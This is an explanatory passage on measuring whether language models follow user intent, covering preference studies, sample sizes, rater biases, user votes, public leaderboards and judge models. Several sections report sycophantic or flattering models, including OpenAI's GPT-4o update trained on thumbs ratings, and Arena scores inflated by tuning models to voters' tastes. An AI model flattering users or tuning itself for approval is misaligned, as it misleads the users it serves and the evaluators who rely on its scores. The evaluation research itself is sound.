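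Papers should show failures alongside successes, ideally in proportion to how often each occurs. A paper reporting a 70% win rate could print ten random comparisons, usually including about three losses, so that readers see what the new model does badly as well as what it does well. Ouyang and colleagues showed InstructGPT's mistakes in a separate figure in the main text but put the Swedish story in the appendix.

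Finally, authors can release all outputs, with the prompts and sampling settings, so that readers can draw their own samples. The settings matter because they can differ between models. Ouyang and colleagues used a lower temperature (less randomness) for GPT-3 than for InstructGPT in their appendix examples because GPT-3 did poorly at high temperatures.

Finding every common kind of failure requires reading far more outputs than fit in a few printed pages. The Good-Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next output will reveal a new kind of failure. If 12 of 100 random outputs each contain a kind of failure found nowhere else in the sample, that chance is about 12%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a stricter version for developers who keep checking the results as they test. They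 tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a judge model's descriptions yielded 538 kinds of failure. On average, they had to draw 3,045 sessions before the method could put the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session below 10%.

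## Preference studies with paid raters

In a blind pairwise study, researchers pay people to compare two models' responses to the same prompt without telling them which model wrote which. The resulting win rate is an estimate of how often people prefer the new model, which a handful of printed examples can't provide. Whether it is also evidence that the model better follows user intent depends on the study's design and on what the raters respond to.

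### Running a blind comparison

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model rewrites emails better than an old one. The researchers collect real requests and randomly select test prompts from them, because the win rate will only apply to prompts like those tested. For each prompt, they generate one response from each model with the settings users would get, and they keep every response.

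Next, the researchers hide the source of each response from the raters. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labels naming a human or an AI as the writer biased people's judgments of faulty arguments. The researchers also randomize the order of the prompts and which response comes first. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, found that raters gave somewhat higher scores to whichever response they saw second, so always showing the new model's response second would inflate its scores.

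Raters need a way to report that they see no difference. In a small check described in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared answers from two versions of an assistant and marked 39 of 96 pairs as equally good. If they had been forced to choose, they would have guessed on those 39 or chosen by tone. A five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", also records how strong each preference is. The rating format can affect the result. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes pairs of responses for which people who scored each response and people who ranked the two disagreed about the winner.

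The wording of the question matters at least as much. To support a claim about following intent, a study should ask raters "Which response better does what the writer wanted?" rather than "Which response do you prefer?" If the person who wrote the prompt can add a sentence about what the email is for, raters should see it. Raters shouldn't see a model's opinion, because it can influence theirs. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, found that people who saw a model's suggested labels moved their own labels toward them. Models looked much more accurate when scored against those labels.

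Most studies screen raters for attention. Broukhim and colleagues paired a coherent response with a nonsensical one, and 5 of their 53 text raters preferred the nonsense. Screening raters for agreement with the researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is riskier because it builds the researchers' preferences into the measurement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) argues that when users have to agree with a model's decisions, developers should test it on data representing those users' preferences.

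Researchers should write down the main comparison, the rule for ties and the grounds for excluding raters before they look at any results. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of whether language models overstate scientific findings, is a good example of how to report all this. Its raters judged which of two texts stated a claim more confidently, without knowing that a language model had written one of them. The appendix reports the randomization, the five screening checks and the reason for each of the nine exclusions: three people spent too long away from the screen, one clicked quickly through identical answers, and five failed the attention check.

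### How many comparisons a study needs

The number of comparisons depends mainly on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. If people truly prefer the new model in a share *p* of comparisons, and δ is the distance between *p* and 50%, the study needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

independent comparisons. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are really equal, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Telling 55% from 50% therefore takes about 780 comparisons. For 90% power, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the equivalent rule of 2.63/δ².

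| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 65% | 90 | 120 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The figures also exclude ties, which don't show which model raters prefer. If 15% of comparisons end in ties, the researchers need about 920 comparisons to get 780 decisive ones. If 41% end in ties, as in the check with eight people, they need about 1,310.

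Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 implies a full study of about 731. But the 95% confidence interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the pilot is too imprecise to show which model is ahead. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter to users and choose a sample size that can detect it.

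Lee also proves that when all kinds of prompt are about equally informative, changing how judgments are distributed among them cannot make up for a study being too small. Curated prompts can help. Lee found that MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, had about a third less variation between prompts than open-ended chat, which made differences between models easier to detect. However, the result then describes the curated prompts and may not hold for ordinary requests.

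A study that is too small will often find no significant difference between models that do differ, so researchers usually can't conclude from such a study that the new model is "as good as" the old one.

### When judgments are not independent

The 780 comparisons have to be independent, but in practice they rarely are. If ten raters compare the same two emails, and one email leaves out the deadline, their ten judgments mostly repeat one piece of information. If a rater who likes long answers judges 40 pairs, that preference affects all 40 judgments.

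Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Kaur applies to tests of AI models:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho \qquad\qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

Here *m* is the number of judgments in each group, such as those on one prompt, and ρ is the correlation between judgments in the same group. The table applies the formula to 780 judgments, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between judgments of the same prompt and 0.05 between judgments by the same rater. When prompts and raters both repeat, their contributions are added together.

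| How researchers collect 780 judgments | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| A new prompt and a new rater each time | 1.0 | 780 |
| 78 prompts, ten judgments on each, no rater used twice | 2.8 | 279 |
| 780 prompts, 20 raters with 39 judgments each | 2.9 | 269 |
| 78 prompts and 20 raters | 4.7 | 166 |

With an effective sample of 166, the chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% falls from 80% to about 25%. Hiring more raters would help, but in this example even an unlimited number judging the same 78 prompts couldn't raise the effective sample above 390. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* describes the same limit for psychology experiments in general, where adding participants without adding materials raises power only to a maximum, which may be low.

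The correction is often large in real data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard error of a model's score on DROP, the reading test on which InstructGPT did badly. DROP asks many questions about each passage, and accounting for this tripled the standard error. Miller also warns that several answers to the same question are not independent, so sampling five responses per prompt doesn't multiply the sample size by five.

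The usual remedy is to average the judgments on each prompt before calculating the error, but this accounts only for repeated prompts, not repeated raters. To account for both, researchers can fit a model with separate random effects for prompts and raters, as Broukhim and colleagues did, or repeatedly resample both. Standard corrections also need many groups, such as raters. According to *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, the accepted minimum is about 50, and with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12%. Many rater studies, including InstructGPT's, have fewer than 50 raters.

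In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how many more ratings a comparison needs when it accounts for who gave them. They simulated a comparison between a good model and a deliberately degraded one, using data in which people had rated toxic comments in batches of 20. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough for a significant difference in wins. When it kept each batch with its own raters, the comparison needed 2,500. Other researchers can make this correction only if a dataset identifies which judgments came from the same rater, and many datasets don't.

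The arithmetic so far favors many prompts with one judgment each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that for a fixed budget as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results. The conclusions differ mostly because the goals differ. That line of research scores a model on how well it reproduces the ratings of a pool of people, and estimating what the pool thinks of one item takes many raters. For estimating an average win rate, more prompts are usually a better use of the budget. But single judgments hide disagreement between raters, as they did in the InstructGPT study, so it makes sense to spend part of the budget on getting several raters to judge each prompt in a random subset.

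### The argument for win rates

Zhang and Ranganath derive their result, that only a form of win rate respects preference data, from two conditions that any score should meet. Given one prompt and one response from each model, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the new model's response. And the score on a mixture must be the weighted average of the scores on its parts, whether it mixes prompts, responses or baselines. Any test set breaks down into single cases of one prompt and two responses, so the score has to be an average over those cases:

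$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\,h\big(P(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\big)\,\right]$$

*h* can be any increasing function of the preference probability. If *h* leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate.

This excludes some popular measures, such as ranking accuracy, which is the share of stored response pairs that a model puts in the same order as people did. Ranking accuracy doesn't meet the averaging condition because the model might almost never write the stored responses itself.

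The choice of *h* can decide which model wins. Suppose people prefer model A to the baseline 60% of the time on every prompt, and prefer model B 95% of the time on half the prompts and 20% on the other half. The ordinary win rates are 60% for A and 57.5% for B. If *h* converts each probability to log-odds before averaging, A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.78. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model's average score is equivalent to the log-odds version, so a model can have a higher average reward than another but a lower win rate, even if both figures are correct.

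A rater's preference is still not the same as a user's intent, and the proof does not address the difference because it takes the preferences as given. Zhang and Ranganath describe those preferences as "defined by the environment" in which researchers collect them. The proof also covers only scores built from preference data. Counting how many shortened emails keep their deadline would fail the proof's conditions, because the count does not depend on anyone's preferences, yet it is better evidence that the model did what a user with a deadline wanted.

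### What sways raters

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) tested what raters reward in responses from 2023 models. One group of crowdworkers scored responses for overall quality, and a separate group marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less.

The researchers then instructed the models to answer either cautiously or assertively, without telling the crowdworkers, and checked a sample of the responses themselves. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors and misstatements in both kinds of response, underestimating error rates by 5 to 8 percentage points for cautious responses and 17 to 22 points for assertive ones. Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but this alone doesn't show that tone was the cause,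 since better responses may also sound more confident.

These raters were paying attention. When one of the two responses belonged to a different prompt, they scored it lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as less factual, even though being attached to the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false. Their general impression of the response had apparently influenced their answers to the specific questions. It is still worth asking about each kind of failure separately, as the InstructGPT study did, but the answers may not be as independent as they look.

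*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined about 5,200 choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The visitors were volunteers who wrote their own prompts, so the results apply only loosely to paid raters. GPT-4-Turbo scored each pair of responses on 29 properties, and the researchers estimated how much each property affected the choice. All else equal, people chose the response with fewer severe errors 63% of the time. That fell to 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones, which is no better than chance. Users disliked responses that admitted limits, and when they had expressed an opinion, support for it was among the three properties they favored most.

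The results may somewhat exaggerate how little people cared about errors. GPT-4-Turbo labeled the errors, and the researchers agreed with 85% of its labels when they checked them. Mislabeled errors would make people seem more indifferent than they were.

Both studies used models that are long out of date, but newer experiments have found similar effects of tone. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted an AI partner's wrong statements 59% of the time when it stated them plainly and 34% when it hedged them, while acceptance of correct statements barely changed. In that version the AI hedged only the wrong statements, which no real model can do. In another version it hedged according to its own uncertainty, and its misplaced hedges made people rate correct statements as less likely to be right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across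 languages* (2025) reports that people also rely too much on overconfident models in languages other than English.

In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses about 9% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to explain that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

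Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people either discuss policy questions with it or get its feedback on emails they had written. When a simulated user kept pushing back, the model answered 81.9% of test questions correctly if told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% if told to flatter. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the default. But they didn't rate the flattering version any higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time in a separate test. The researchers detected no difference in the quality of the finished emails.

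This makes it harder to use approval to show that a model has become more accurate. If a developer trained a model to defer less, its ratings could fall even though the emails people ended up with were just as good. Paid raters might be less swayed by agreement, because they have no stake in a stranger's opinions. But one of the two experiments that found the 9% effect used hypothetical situations, so agreement can sway people even outside a live conversation.

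Researchers can check their own data for features that influence raters' preferences. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break text representations into separate features, to find what distinguishes preferred responses without deciding in advance what to look for. Across seven datasets, a small number of understandable features accounted for most of the preference signal. If those features are warmth and length in a given study, researchers should hesitate to describe its win rate as a gain in following intent.

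### Whether raters have a preference to report

All of this assumes that a rater has a preference and reports it, perhaps with some bias. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to describe three ways this assumption can fail.

A rater may have no opinion and answer anyway because the task requires one. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and discovered them when they asked the same people the same political questions months apart and got nearly unrelated answers. Other preferences are real but formed on the spot from whatever seems important then, so changing the wording or order can change the answer. Raters may also understand the question differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A rater who takes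 it to mean supportive will consistently choose the more graceful email and overlook whether it gets the deadline right.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers collected 44 cases in which someone had rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are.

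In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. Such extremes were uncommon, but 16.7% of paired ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent raters also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

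That figure comes from ratings of harm, a question of values on which people have reason to be torn, so it is not an estimate of the share of model comparisons that would flip. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between clearly better and worse responses probably reflect stable preferences. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters leads to better models. Part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters who see less harm also changes whose values the verdict represents.

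Judging a shortened email probably falls somewhere between making a value judgment and spotting a clear difference in quality. Most raters would agree that leaving out a deadline is bad, once they noticed it was missing. But before taking part in the study, a rater may never have considered whether the story about the supplier should stay.

Broukhim and colleagues measured how much individual raters differ, using responses to 100 prompts. Only about 24% of the variation in one person's ratings of written responses reflected differences between the responses that other raters also perceived. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised this to 74%. When another group heard the same responses read aloud, the two groups on average preferred the same response on only 53 of the prompts. Many prompts were near-ties, and agreement improved where preferences were clearer, but the result fits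 the idea that people partly construct their preferences while judging.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into a study from the start. Researchers can show raters some pairs again after a few days, reword some prompts without changing their meaning, and reverse the order of some responses. They can also let raters answer "I don't know", which greatly changes the results of opinion surveys. To find out whether raters interpret the question differently, researchers need another approach, such as asking them what they took "helpful" to mean, because repeating the question only shows that each rater's interpretation is stable.

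Few published comparisons include such a retest. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, includes a small one. Ten people compared pairs of responses to their own earlier queries, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 73.9% of the preferences they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better", though with so few people the gap could be due to chance. These participants knew what they had wanted when they wrote the queries, so it would be surprising if strangers were much more consistent.

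Random rating errors pull a win rate toward 50%. For a rough calculation, suppose each person has a fixed preference but reports the wrong one at random with probability *e*. Two reports then match with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*², so a match rate of 68% implies that *e* is 20%. At that error rate, a model that people truly prefer 70% of the time would win only 62% of comparisons, and a true 55% would appear as 53%. Detecting the smaller lead would take about 2,200 independent comparisons instead of the 780 needed without errors. More comparisons can overcome random errors, but if raters consistently favor an assertive tone or agreement, a larger study would only estimate the biased win rate more precisely.

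## Votes, ratings and results from the users themselves

A user who asks for a shorter email knows whether the client is already angry, whether the story about the supplier is padding, and whether the form must be returned by Friday. No instructions can give an outside rater all of this context, so asking users directly removes the guesswork that limited the InstructGPT study.

Users know best what they meant by a request, but they often misjudge whether the response achieved it. Many turn to a model because they can't do the task themselves, which makes it hard for them to check the answer. They also tend to rate a response before they have used it. A user in a hurry may give a thumbs-up to a well-written email requesting a form, then discover a week later, when no form has come back, that the email didn't include the deadline.

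### When users and outsiders judge the same work

For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) collected 314 conversations between crowdworkers and two chatbots. In half of them, the crowdworker described an emotional experience, and in the rest they asked about an assigned topic, such as the piano. Each crowdworker then rated the conversation from 1 to 5. For 96 conversations, three outsiders read the transcript and answered the same rating questions as if they had been the user.

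In the emotional conversations, the correlation between the outsiders' average preference and the user's was only 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 50. In the other conversations, it was 0.35. One user, who was excited about moving out west, gave the chatbot a 1, while the outsiders gave it an average of 3.67.

Some of this gap is noise, because the outsiders' agreement with one another was below 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.25, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.5, and correcting for that would raise the two correlations to roughly 0.2 and 0.5. So outsiders could partly judge what users liked when the conversation was about a topic, but much less when it was about feelings. They might do better still with a practical request, since neither kind of conversation had a task to complete.

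*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied practical requests, but with simulated users. It used 74 tasks for agents that operate a web browser, such as ordering food or sending an offer to a freelancer. A language model played 44 invented people, rewriting each task in the person's own words, answering the agent's questions and rating the outcome. A checker separately scored the outcome against the original task. Nine agents met 69% of the requirements on average with the original instructions, and 44% with an invented person's version.

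The checker and the simulated users often disagreed. When an agent fully completed a rewritten task, the simulated user gave it the top rating 62.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the original wording. When an agent failed a task that required an action, the user believed 56% of the time that the task was done. This fell to 27% after the user saw what had changed on the website.

In some of these cases, the user's rating was arguably more accurate than the checker's result. One simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything was sent. The agent stopped before sending the offer, as the user wanted, and the user rated it 5 out of 5. The checker recorded a failure because the offer had not been sent.

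The size of these effects among real people is unknown. Li and colleagues warn that simulated ratings can't replace real ones, and they cite a comparison with 451 people in which simulated users were more polite, wordier and more complete in their opening requests. But the drop from 56% to 27% suggests that any user study could easily be improved by showing people the result before asking whether they are satisfied.

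### Which users, and how predictable they are

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked how much preferences differ between groups of users. They work at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, and call their project HUMAINE. The full paper covers 23,404 people in the UK and US, 28 models, and 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics. The abstract on the ICLR 2026 conference website gives 21,352 people and 27 models.

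Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. The participant then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four qualities. These people fall somewhere between raters and users. Like users, they knew what they had meant by their messages, but Prolific was paying them to have the conversation, and many may not have needed the answers.

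Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

Ranks also shift by chance, especially among the many models whose scores were too close to separate. But chance should have shifted ranks about as much across political and ethnic groups as across age groups, so the extra shift by age is probably real. A developer whose testers are mostly young could therefore report a gain for "users" that older users wouldn't notice.

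Participants declared a tie only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. Either the models were similar in this respect or a short conversation on a topic of the user's choice rarely tests it. An overall vote is therefore little evidence of whether users could rely on what the model told them.

Prolific's follow-up, *The State of HUMAINE*, tried to predict people's choices from their conversations, using data on 51 models collected through June 2026. It measured features such as length, hedging, flattery and apparent quality. The best predictions were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Having a language model read both responses and predict the winner added about one percentage point, even when the model also saw the person's past reasoning.

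The remaining third of choices may depend on things only the user knew, such as whether an answer fit their situation. People may also choose differently when asked again, and Prolific hasn't yet run the retest that could separate the two explanations. It reports that a single overall impression accounts for 65% of the variance in participants' five ratings, and suggests that the closeness to the 66% figure for choices is probably no coincidence. That is hard to accept because the two figures are on different scales, since guessing would get half the choices right but explain none of the variance.

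Prolific also found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. This is consistent with the earlier finding about age, because a slight tendency shared by thousands of people can move a model several places among close competitors and still be almost useless for predicting what any one of them will choose.

### Feedback from people using a product

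People who are already using a chatbot for their own purposes are closer to the users that a claim about following intent describes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on such people's votes. Scale's chat application occasionally offered them a comparison between the model they were using and a rival, without naming either. They could decline before seeing the responses. If they accepted, they could choose a winner or mark both responses good or both bad. Because the conversation continued from the winning response, they had a practical reason to choose well, which a paid rater lacks.

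Their votes still strongly favored long responses. A response 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI corrected for this by adding differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{model 1 wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 - \beta_2 + \gamma \cdot \phi)}}$$

Here β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the two models, φ contains the differences in length, formatting and loading time, and γ measures how much each difference affects votes. Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

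Correcting for length can remove some of the credit a response deserves. For example, one shortened email may be longer than another because it kept the deadline. The preference for length also isn't universal, since longer responses won slightly less often in Prolific's data. The two groups of people and the analyses differed, so a correction that suits one product may not suit another.

Asking users to compare answers interrupts them, and voluntary ratings are rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers rated 0.6% of turns with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers looked for feedback in the developers' next prompts instead, since a message like "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" also shows what the developer thought of the previous answer. A language model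 found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. In a sample that two of the researchers labeled by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time.

This method misses developers who give up or repair the code themselves, because they send no further prompt. About a third of the conversations had only one prompt and so gave no signal. Nam and colleagues stress that they measured perception, not correctness, since a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased by one with a subtle bug. They recommend the method mainly for finding conversations worth reading. Its results would be weak evidence for ranking two models, particularly if one model's mistakes were harder to notice.

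### When developers train on approval

The best-known case of user approval misleading a developer is OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, although its testers had sensed that something was off, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

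The early users may well have genuinely approved of the model, but their approval didn't show that it served them well. OpenAI published no approval figures and no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings, so the explanation remains the company's own assessment.

Prolific's data suggest that such a preference for flattery can be small. A response that was one standard deviation more flattering than the other won about 53% of the time, after accounting for which model was generally better. A response that was one standard deviation better at achieving the user's goal won about 56% of the time. A three-point edge hardly matters in one conversation, but a model trained on millions of votes can learn to exploit it.

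Prolific points out that if all models became more flattering together, their leaderboard positions wouldn't change. The change would show up in a comparison between a developer's new model and its old one, but it would look like an improvement.

### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, which began as a Berkeley research project in 2023 and is now called Arena, lets visitors vote between two anonymous models on their own prompts. The site converts the votes into Bradley-Terry scores, on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%. Voters know what they meant by their prompts, but high scores attract attention, so developers may choose or train their models to win votes.

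Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Developers could test many versions and publish only the score of the one they chose. Every measured score contains some luck, so the best of several scores will on average be too high, even if all the versions are equally good:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\beta_k\right]$$

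Here β̂ₖ is the measured score of version *k*, and *N* is the number of versions. To test this on the real site, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues put their simulated gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that these numbers depend on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a 50% win rate to 51.6%.

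Arena also objected that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so their scores weren't meaningfully different. That is correct, but it supports the critics' argument, because publishing the higher of two scores that differ only by luck inflates the result. Arena's better argument is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release. Nobody chose the model based on those new votes, so the lucky part of its score fades.

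More votes can't correct for a developer tuning a model to voters' tastes. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in Arena was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025). More votes from the same kind of visitor would presumably have kept favoring that version. Arena later added the version that Meta had released for download.

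Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much a developer could gain from such tuning. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts scored by a judge model, with no human votes. The experiment shows that training on Arena prompts helps with similar prompts, but it doesn't measure how far a model would rise on the public leaderboard.

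Both sides have a stake in the argument. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which submits its models to Arena. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. But Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release, and it lists retired models publicly. These rules deal with lucky scores better than with tuning. Arena also doesn't publish the scores that Willison thought would help outsiders see how well developers were doing.

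Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes that people cast during ordinary chats, much as Scale did. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these voters favored the response on the left and models from the company whose model had given the earlier answers, and the site now corrects for both biases.

In June, Arena added a leaderboard for agents that uses signs of success or trouble, such as file downloads, retries and disapproval. One measure, steerability, originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. In September, Arena changed the definition to include every turn it could judge.

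### Measuring results instead of satisfaction

Even people who know what they want can misjudge whether AI helped them get it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

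A survey of these developers would have been good evidence that they were satisfied but poor evidence of how fast they worked. They may have wanted more than speed, though, and some may have been happy to spend a little longer on work that felt easier.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part before, and 4% less for new recruits. Both margins of error included zero. Some developers had declined to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which random assignment can't correct for, so METR thought the true gains were probably larger.

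*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean, Payne and colleagues, found a gap between the medical knowledge in a model and what its users get from it. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name a relevant condition and decide what to do, from caring for themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use.

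When given the full descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and they did no better than the control group on either question. Some left out important details, and some didn't use a correct suggestion from the model. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a test that starts with a complete description can't measure that. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone who was really ill might have described the symptoms more fully or listened more carefully.

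Neither trial compared an old model with its successor, as an intent-following claim requires. A developer could do this by randomly assigning users to one of the two models and following up later. For the email, the developer would ask users a week later whether the client had returned the form and whether they had needed to write again. Clients forget forms for reasons unrelated to the email, so such a trial would need far more users than a preference study to detect the same improvement.

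## Win rates awarded by a judge model

Following users for a week to see whether a response solved their problem is too expensive for most research projects, and even paid raters are slow. Many papers therefore use a judge model to compare responses.

Judge models cost much less than human raters. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Human Response-Guided Evaluation of Instruction Following in Language Models*, paid raters $16 an hour, and each judgment took about three minutes, or about 80 cents of rater time. At that rate, the 780 comparisons needed to tell a 55% win rate from 50% would cost about $620 and take 39 hours of rating time. If a judge model reads 2,000 tokens per comparison and judges each pair twice, the input for the same study would cost between 50 cents and $16 at the April 2026 prices listed by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) in *Reliability without Validity*.

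Comparisons are also easier to repeat with a judge model than with people. Anyone can download an open-weight judge and rerun them with the same prompt and settings, but a company can change or retire a closed model at any time. Because judging is cheap, researchers can use thousands of prompts and repeat the test after every change in training.

### How the number is made

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give the judge a question and two models' responses, and it picks the better response or declares a tie. They then repeat the comparison with the responses in the opposite order. A model wins only if the judge picks its response both times, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.

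The choice of prompts can reverse the result. Lyu's team tested an open model, Tulu 3 70B, before and after a stage of preference training. Against the same baseline, its overall win rate rose from 23.6% to 42.8%. On brainstorming it rose from 2.8% to 51.3%, but on questions about tables of figures it fell from 60.4% to 25.4%.

The judging instructions had a smaller effect. When Lyu and colleagues gave one judge four versions of the instructions, its agreement with human raters ranged from 65.6% to 68.4%. Agreement was highest when the judge received the same guidelines and examples as the raters. But a judge that follows the raters' guidelines also reproduces any flaw in them, such as an instruction to pick the better response overall instead of the one that does what the writer wanted.

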